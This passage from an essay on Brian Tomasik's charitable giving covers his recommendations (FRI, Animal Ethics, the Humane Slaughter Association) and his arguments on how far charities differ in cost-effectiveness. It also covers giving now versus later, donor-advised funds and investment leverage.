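| Unclear | | Effect of vegetarianism on wild animals | Whether friendly AI is better or worse than a paperclip maximiser |

Tomasik's verdict on MIRI is hard to reconcile with the last row. He called its impact very positive, though he was unsure whether the outcome it worked for was better than the one it worked to prevent. His verdict must have depended on the hope of compromise between value systems.

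### Research instead of donations

After these reversals, Tomasik concluded that people who want to reduce suffering should spend several years on basic questions before concentrating on particular campaigns. From 2014 he put most of his resources into that research at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), working with friends in Switzerland. He contributed labour, and neither his own record nor the 2018 compilation lists a cash gift to FRI. By 2018 it was his top recommendation, with a note that he had co-founded it and volunteered there.

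Tomasik gave small amounts to Animal Ethics, which raises concern about wild animals and encourages academics to study their welfare. It was similar to the charity he had offered seed money for in 2009 and was still waiting for in 2012. But Animal Ethics did not exist before 2013, the year he gave up his salary. In 2014 he planned to help it further if it ran short of money for new staff, and he referred to the charity as "we".

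Another way to cope with uncertainty is to choose work that looks good in many possible futures. Tomasik recommends this in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, an essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk (formerly FRI). His examples include encouraging cooperation and philosophical inquiry. He concedes that people with unusual values have more reason to be wary, but thinks a more reflective society would probably benefit them too.

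### How far apart charities are

In 2014 Tomasik also abandoned the kind of reasoning he had used against Arepo. In "Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness", he rejects claims that work on the far future is 10<sup>30</sup> times more important than work on present problems. Anything done now, including curing blindness, may affect the whole future, so the huge number of future beings makes both kinds of work more important. He suspects that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and charities within one field by less than about five times. These are differences in expected value after long study, and some charities may do harm.

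Tomasik argues that side effects, such as training staff or changing donors' attitudes, narrow the gap between charities. In his example, charity A scores 1,000 on its main goal and charity B scores 1. On three other effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is 147 times as good as B, rather than 1,000 times. Supporters also move between causes. If 5% of the people drawn to one cause go on to a better one, recruiting for the first is worth about 5% as much as recruiting for the second, even if the first cause does nothing useful. Replaceability narrows the gap too, since an outstanding charity is more likely to find other donors.

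A reply that month, *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), questions whether side effects should be added to direct impact. If total impact is instead direct impact multiplied by a factor for side effects (I = D × F), and D and F are independent, the expected total is E[D] × E[F]. Two charities with the same E[F] but a thousandfold difference in E[D] then differ a thousandfold in expected total impact. Tomasik agreed in a comment that some things do multiply, such as the intelligence, experience and connections of a charity's staff. So the dispute is about how often side effects grow in proportion to a charity's main work. The benefits of training staff might grow this way, but the chance that a supporter later discovers a better cause need not.

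*Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* finds that cost-effectiveness estimates for global health programmes fit a power law, in which a few programmes are far better than the rest, though a log-normal distribution also fits well. This is evidence against the view that differences within a field are small, but it covers only direct effects. Benjamin Todd's view is closer to Tomasik's. He guesses that in a field with fairly good data, using the data to choose might do 3 to 10 times as much good as picking at random.

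### What he recommends and what he funds

By June 2022 Tomasik was recommending one kind of charity and planning to give his own money to another. *Brian Tomasik on charity* (Grilo, 2024) reproduces a note in which he ranked the Center for Reducing Suffering first for reducing expected suffering in the long run. He placed the Center on Long-Term Risk close behind and thought the Center for Reducing Suffering needed money more. He disclosed that he advised both. He planned to give his personal wealth over time to charities that work mainly or only on animal welfare. His favourite was the Humane Slaughter Association (HSA), and he was also giving "a bit" to Animal Ethics.

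His explanation is partly psychological. Work on s-risks is abstract, and it is hard to know whether it does more good than harm, so he wanted to avoid feeling that he was "possibly wasting my life on excessive speculation". In 2009 he had considered something similar, writing that he might split his gift between what felt good and what had the highest expected value. His essay on differences between charities makes the choice easier to defend. If HSA is 10 times less effective than the best alternative, choosing it still sacrifices a lot of good, but far less than his reply to Arepo would have implied.

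HSA also avoids both of his worries about vegetarian outreach. More humane slaughter leaves the number of farm animals roughly unchanged, and HSA doesn't tell people to leave nature alone. Tomasik thinks slaughter may account for a third or more of farmed animals' suffering, because he gives extreme pain so much weight.

Tomasik (2015), in *Why I support the Humane Slaughter Association*, estimates that HSA may have prevented one painful fish death for every $50 it received. His example is electrical stunning for British trout, which HSA helped to develop:

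- He starts with 50 million trout farmed in the European Union each year, the bottom of a range that reaches 900 million, and takes Britain's share by population, 64/500.
- He assumes that 20% of British trout go through the stunners, although the manufacturer claimed 95%.
- He counts a stunned death as half as bad as suffocation, and gives the stunning a one-in-four chance of working properly. This leaves the equivalent of 160,000 suffocations prevented a year.
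- He credits HSA with 20% of the achievement, or about 30,000 a year.
- He triples its annual budget of about $500,000 to allow for unpaid effort, and divides $1.5 million by 30,000 to get $50.

The estimate is deliberately cautious. Using 900 million trout and the manufacturer's 95% figure would bring the cost below $1. But the estimate is based on one of HSA's best successes, and most of HSA's work concerns larger animals, of which there are far fewer. Rethink Priorities estimates that persuading retailers in France, Italy and Spain to require better fish slaughter could benefit 2 to 36 animals per dollar, if pilot work succeeds. It counts every animal helped, while Tomasik counts only the equivalent of a whole painful death prevented, so its apparently much lower cost per animal isn't directly comparable with his.

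Tomasik takes the objections seriously in his essay on Reducing Suffering. The most awkward is that humane slaughter may make people comfortable with eating meat. He cites a writer who visited a well-regarded ranch, saw workers shoot two of 21 cows twice, and three weeks later ordered a burger made with its beef "without hesitation". Tomasik still thinks reform probably increases concern for animals overall. In 2011, when a member of Felicifia told him that growing up with a law changes minds more than talking to a leafleter does, he defended leaflets. In 2015 he used much the same argument as that member in favour of HSA.

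He became a member of the Humane Slaughter Association (HSA) that year and thought he would probably give it larger sums later. It's less clear how much difference that money would make. HSA had about £3.6 million invested, and in seven of the eight years to March 2014 it had spent less than it took in. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since recommended a grant to HSA of £430,915 (about $570,000) over two years for research on wild-caught fish, which Tomasik had listed as work HSA had yet to begin. The need is large, since HSA says that fishers kill over a trillion such fish a year without stunning them. But the first question on the list Tomasik drew up for HSA in 2015 was how much more money it could use.

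## Whether to give now or later

Tomasik had planned to invest his earnings until he was "older and wiser", but he gave up this plan for what he called financial reasons. He later wrote that he gave annually mainly because Microsoft matched his donations, doubling them. Tomasik (2012) explained in *Advice for Donors with Capital Gains* that he had to donate $12,000 each year to get the full match.

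If investments earn 7% a year after inflation, money doubles in about ten years. A match that doubles a gift made now therefore beats waiting for any shorter period, provided charities stay equally good. If the donor expects to choose a better charity later, a shorter wait can equal the match. Invested money grows by 40% in five years, so a five-year wait beats the match if the charity chosen then is at least 43% better.

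Tomasik's first matched gift is a doubtful case by this standard. He later feared that SIAI did net harm, and if he was right, the match doubled the harm from his gift. The match also stopped at $12,000, so he still had to decide what to do with the rest of his savings.

### Recruits who recruit

The best-known argument for hurrying is the haste consideration, which Matt Wage made in a blog post for 80,000 Hours. If you persuade one other person to become as dedicated and effective an altruist as you are, you do as much good as you would through a lifetime of your own altruism. That person can recruit others in turn, so waiting even a year or two seems to lose a great deal of good.

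Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, first published in 2013, treats this as a claim about rates of return. If it takes N years to create another person like yourself, the annual return r satisfies

(1 + r)<sup>N</sup> = 2

If N = 2, the return is 41% a year, far above stock market returns, but if N = 10 it is about 7%, no better than investing. Even under Wage's assumptions, recruitment has to be fairly quick for giving now to beat waiting.

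Tomasik's objection is that growth like this can't continue. Movements run out of people to persuade, so their size is more likely to follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. He gives an example with 23 periods:

1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46, then 50 in each of the remaining 15 periods

The total is 884. If everything starts one period earlier, the series begins with 2, has 16 periods at 50, and totals 933. The early start adds only 49, or 5.5%, though someone who saw only the first few periods would think it doubles everything.

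The two series contain the same numbers, except that the early start replaces the 1 at the beginning with another 50 at the end. The gain is therefore the plateau value minus the first term, however steep the growth in between. The longer the plateau lasts, the smaller the gain is as a share of the total. If the plateau lasted 100 periods instead of 15, the gain would still be 49, which is less than 1% of the total.

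Tomasik applies this to vegetarian campaigns. Suppose the number of vegetarians grows by 20% a year, but everyone would eventually become vegetarian anyway. Then outreach this year isn't 20% more important than outreach next year, because it only makes the same outcome happen sooner. He thinks even this model is too optimistic, since most movements shrink after their peak. Occupy Wall Street got public attention only briefly, and many of the online communities he once belonged to have died out.

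He also tests the haste consideration on the past. If a movement grew by 50% a year from 1975, a year of one person's work in 1975 would be worth 58 such years in 1985 and 191,751 in 2005. Tomasik finds it implausible that one activist of his parents' generation mattered as much as almost 200,000 of his own. The growth rate is also implausible, because it would have turned 1,000 members in 1975 into about 192 million by 2005. So the test is good evidence that rapid growth stops, but weaker evidence about the value of joining early.

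### What one early supporter adds

The 5.5% is what a whole movement gains by starting a period sooner, but an individual deciding when to act needs to know how much one extra supporter adds now compared with later. In Tomasik's series, one extra supporter at the start turns the 1 into a 2 and adds 49 to the total. One extra supporter in the fourth period turns the 7 into an 8, about a seventh of the way to the next value of 14. This moves the curve forward by about a seventh of a period and adds only roughly 6.

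Early work can thus be worth several times as much as later work even when growth levels off, although the plateau limits how much anyone can add in total. Tomasik's conclusion also requires that somebody else would have started the movement soon anyway, which is the replaceability argument applied to founders instead of employees. He presumes this about Peter Singer, who helped to found the modern Western animal-rights movement. He thinks the movement would still have emerged without Singer, perhaps slightly smaller or a few years later.

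Tomasik quotes a related comment that the philosopher Toby Ord left on Wage's post. Ord pointed out that if only four people would ever be interested in a cause, you might convince all of them whether you started early or late, so haste would gain little. He still thought it uncontroversial that building a movement could easily be the most important work at its start. But he doubted that people would join a group whose members did nothing except recruit, and suggested that perhaps half its effort should go into the work itself.

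The logistic argument also assumes that the curve ends at the same plateau whatever anyone does. Tomasik makes an exception for causes that might never win. He fears that without people who raise concern for wild animals, society might come to value wilderness for its own sake and spread life through the universe. Work on this could help determine which future happens for billions of years, so the possible gain is far larger than one extra period at the plateau. He adds that even here, doing the work next year may not be much worse than doing it today, provided next year isn't too late.

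### Deadlines and changes of heart

Tomasik's main reason for giving soon is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may set such a deadline. He thinks AGI, once built, might preserve whatever values it starts with, so efforts to shape humanity's values would matter a great deal before then and hardly at all afterwards. A movement's influence would therefore depend on its size when AGI arrives. In his series, starting one period earlier doubles that size if AGI comes in the fourth period (14 instead of 7), raises it by 28% if AGI comes in the seventh (46 instead of 36), and makes no difference if AGI comes in the ninth or later.

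So giving soon matters most if AGI arrives while a movement is still growing fast. AI has advanced very quickly since Tomasik revised the essay in 2018, so donors in 2026 have more reason to plan for AGI arriving early. If it does, a small, young cause such as wild-animal suffering would still be growing fast.

Another reason to give sooner is that people lose their idealism. Tomasik cites a study led by Harvard psychologists, who found that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change over the next ten years. He advises altruists to discount each future year by the chance that they will have stopped caring by then. If that chance rose by 3 percentage points a year, it would offset nearly half of a 7% annual investment return at first.

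He also counts investment returns as a reason for haste, because money raised this year rather than next has longer to grow. This supports earning or fundraising early but not spending early, since investment returns normally favour waiting.

Some charities would much rather have money now than later. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that he would very likely take $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years. That implies a discount rate of about 15% a year, 10 percentage points more than the roughly 5% that Tomasik expected from shares. One of Soares's arguments was that AI safety would have more money later. Tomasik replied that this alone is no reason to hurry. If $20 million is certain to arrive later, giving $1 million now may achieve about the same as raising the later sum to $21 million. Early money is worth more if it helps to attract the later funding, or if it gives MIRI more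 influence over the field before it grows. Tomasik found both points sensible but was unsure of the exact rate.

He did not apply that rate to altruism as a whole. At 10% a year, a dollar donated in 2000 would do 17 times as much good as a dollar donated in 2030, after adjusting for inflation. He doubted this, because new opportunities appear as old ones close, much as investors keep finding undervalued companies after the price of one has risen.

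### Waiting in order to learn

Still, Tomasik's main reason for waiting is that donors learn. Even after many years of study, his estimates of how much good an option does changed by factors of 1.5, 3, 10 or 100, and sometimes from good to harmful. By comparison, investments growing at 7% a year take 16 years to triple and 34 years to grow tenfold. In the Felicifia thread *Risk Premiums* (2009), he had already argued that research is more useful for choosing charities than for choosing shares, because charities have nothing like an efficient market.

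The chance of learning that a charity does harm can justify waiting, even if the donor has no better charity to switch to. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 70% chance that a charity does one unit of good per dollar and a 30% chance that it does one unit of harm. Giving now has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units. If three years of study would show which is true, the donor could invest the dollar at 7% a year and give only if the charity turned out to be good, for an expected 0.7 × 1.225 = 0.86 units. This is more than twice as much, but it assumes that the study would be conclusive, which is rare.

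Tomasik thinks that activism is one of the best ways to learn about the world, so he recommends acting now while keeping plenty of time for reflection. Tomasik (2013) also advises large donors to fund several new charities, including some that look second-rate at first, and see which work best. In a post quoted in the comments on Julia Wise's *Giving now vs. later*, Paul Christiano similarly recommended delaying most direct help but not the small set of projects that teach donors where to give.

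Tomasik planned his own giving this way around 2015. In *Should altruists leverage investments*, he calls FRI more urgent than an ordinary charity because its conclusions would help him direct the rest of his money. He preferred to wait at least a decade before making some other donations.

### Committing the money first

People who want time to learn can put their money in a donor-advised fund, where they give it away irrevocably now and choose the charities later. This guards against losing interest in the meantime. In *Utility Maximizing Investing*, utilitymonster (2010) asked Felicifia's members where to invest a little over $100,000 until utilitymonster was more confident about where to give it. Tomasik favoured a donor-advised fund, partly for the tax benefits and partly "to counter the possibility that you change your mind". He guessed that most people who change their minds never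 imagined they would. He couldn't imagine changing his own, but thought it would be overconfident to ignore the risk.

Tomasik had opened his own fund by June 2012. As of January 2013, he planned to put about half of his income into it each year, roughly 20% from his salary and 30% in shares that had risen in value. Half was the most that American donors could deduct from taxable income in one year. Shares were especially useful because someone who bought them for $1,000, held them for over a year and donated them when they were worth $1,200 could deduct the full $1,200 and owed no tax on the $200 gain.

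If he carried out the plan, it may partly explain why the $200,000 total on his résumé is so much larger than the $60,000 of his own money in the matched gifts he lists. He also calls himself one of FRI's main donors in the leverage essay, but his published record doesn't show this.

The fund could pay only registered American charities, so Tomasik could not use it for informal projects or his own living costs. In February 2013 he phoned Fidelity Charitable, which ran the fund, and learned that it could give to a charity he had founded, but not to pay his own salary. After he gave up his salary that year, he could support his own research only with money he had kept outside the fund.

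### How much risk to take

Donors who wait also have to decide how to invest. In his 2007 article for the college newspaper, Tomasik argued that they should choose securities with high systematic risk, meaning ones that rise and fall strongly with the whole market, because these offer higher expected returns. People are right to be cautious with money for themselves, since a second mansion is worth much less to its owner than the first home. Donors have less reason for caution, because sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one.

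By 2013 he had qualified this considerably. Tomasik thought it roughly true of large charities, which can use extra money almost as well as what they already have. A new charity with few donors may depend on its first grants, so its supporters should be cautious. Other people's donations also fall when markets do. Gifts to Yale dropped by 28% in 2008–2009, while the market fell by 38%. A donor whose investments crash at the same time has less to give just when charities most need the money. He also acknowledged evidence that riskier shares may earn lower returns.

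His essay on leverage (borrowing to invest more) shows how much these qualifications matter. Suppose $100 rises or falls by 10% in each of two periods, with equal probability. The four possible results are $121, $99, $99 and $81, with a mean of $100 and a median of $99. If the investor doubles the stake with borrowed money, the results, ignoring interest, are $144, $96, $96 and $64. The mean is still $100, but the median falls to $96. If shares return more than the loan costs, borrowing raises the mean, mostly through a few very good outcomes.

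Tomasik simulated 1,000 investors who each saved about $30,000 a year for 15 years, on top of a $100,000 emergency fund. Some borrowed up to about 82 cents for every dollar of their own.

| Strategy | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth | Average square root of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | $487,907 | $395,493 | 667 |
| Borrowing | $573,986 | $341,617 | 670 |
| No borrowing, with a 50% employer match | $681,900 | $558,923 | 790 |

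Borrowing raised the mean by 17.6% but lowered the median by 13.6%, and it did better than not borrowing in only a third of the runs. The last column is for donors whose each additional dollar does less good than the one before, and for them borrowing made almost no difference. An employer match half as generous as Microsoft's did far better than borrowing on every measure.

For a donor whose money does good in proportion to wealth<sup>α</sup>, Tomasik derives the best ratio of investments to the donor's own money:

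c = (μ − r) ÷ (σ²(1 − α))

Here μ is the expected return (Tomasik used 5.4%), r the interest rate on the loan (3%) and σ the volatility (22%). He guessed that α was about 0.5 for FRI, which gives a ratio of 1.0, or no borrowing. For humane slaughter he guessed 0.8, which gives a ratio of 2.5. He later thought his volatility and interest rate had been too pessimistic, and lower values would favour more borrowing. But the ratio is very sensitive to α, which nobody can measure well.

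In May 2015 Tomasik planned to return to earning to give. He would donate first to charities he already trusted, then put enough into his donor-advised fund to bring his total donations to half his income, and invest most of what remained in funds with threefold leverage. He returned to commercial software only briefly, so he may never have tried this on a large scale.

Altruists still disagree about how much investment risk to take. A commenter on *Against much financial risk tolerance* replied that effective altruism has grown much faster than a typical investor's wages, which could justify a riskier portfolio. *Return stacking funds*, updated in February 2026, still argues that altruists often benefit from leverage. It describes a fund that holds a dollar of shares and a dollar of government bonds for every dollar invested.

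### The wider debate

Peter Hurford favors giving now more than Tomasik does. In *Giving Now Currently Seems to Beat Giving Later*, he argues that donors can pay to recruit others who would never have given otherwise, and so raise more than their investments would earn. He largely avoids the logistic growth argument by limiting his claim to "currently", since a young movement can grow quickly for a while. His argument is weakest in assuming that the recruits would have given nothing without the campaign.

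Wise adds that donations reward charities for showing that their work is effective, and that people who see others giving are more likely to give. She also notes that eradicating smallpox in 1967 instead of 1977 would have spared many people. As in Tomasik's series, the same result would have arrived sooner. The gain would have been small as a share of all future health but enormous for the people who caught smallpox in those ten years.

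MacAskill's *When should an effective altruist donate* examines common intuitions about timing. Most people would think it strange for Harvard to spend its endowment within a few decades, which implies that its money does at least as much good later. Strong arguments for giving now may also be arguments for borrowing to give more, at least when interest rates are low, though few donors who favour giving now go that far.

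Since Tomasik wrote, others have argued more systematically for giving later. *Giving later* argues that most people discount the future too heavily, which keeps investment returns above the economy's growth rate and rewards those who wait. The economist Philip Trammell has made a similar case for patient philanthropy. *The case for investing to give later* (2020) also favours investing, after allowing for the risks that donors' values will change or that someone will seize the assets. It also counts learning as a significant benefit, as Tomasik does.

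Simpler versions of the argument rely mostly on compound interest. *How to vastly increase your charitable impact* calculates that money left for 80 years grows more than 170-fold, which requires a return of about 6.6% a year. Its author, who is 21, makes exceptions for charities at a turning point, for donors who expect an AI boom, and for long-lasting equipment, such as the stunners that the Shrimp Welfare Project gives to producers. In the 2025 discussion of *Giving at death is more effective than giving during life*, one critic objected that inflation would make bed nets more expensive. Using returns after inflation answers this objection. A harder one to answer is that people saved from death or disability go on to help others, so the benefits of giving compound too. The critic also asked why a donor should give at death rather than wait a thousand years.

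MacAskill has more recently argued that large donors should hold shares until an AI-driven intelligence explosion begins and give the money away then. Tomasik's worry about fixed values suggests that this could be too late for anyone trying to change what people care about. The fortune that Anthropic's founders have promised to charity raises the same question that Soares raised about MIRI. By Tomasik's reasoning, smaller donors need not hurry just because that money may arrive. They should give first if their gifts can influence where it goes, for instance by keeping a neglected charity running until the new donors notice it.
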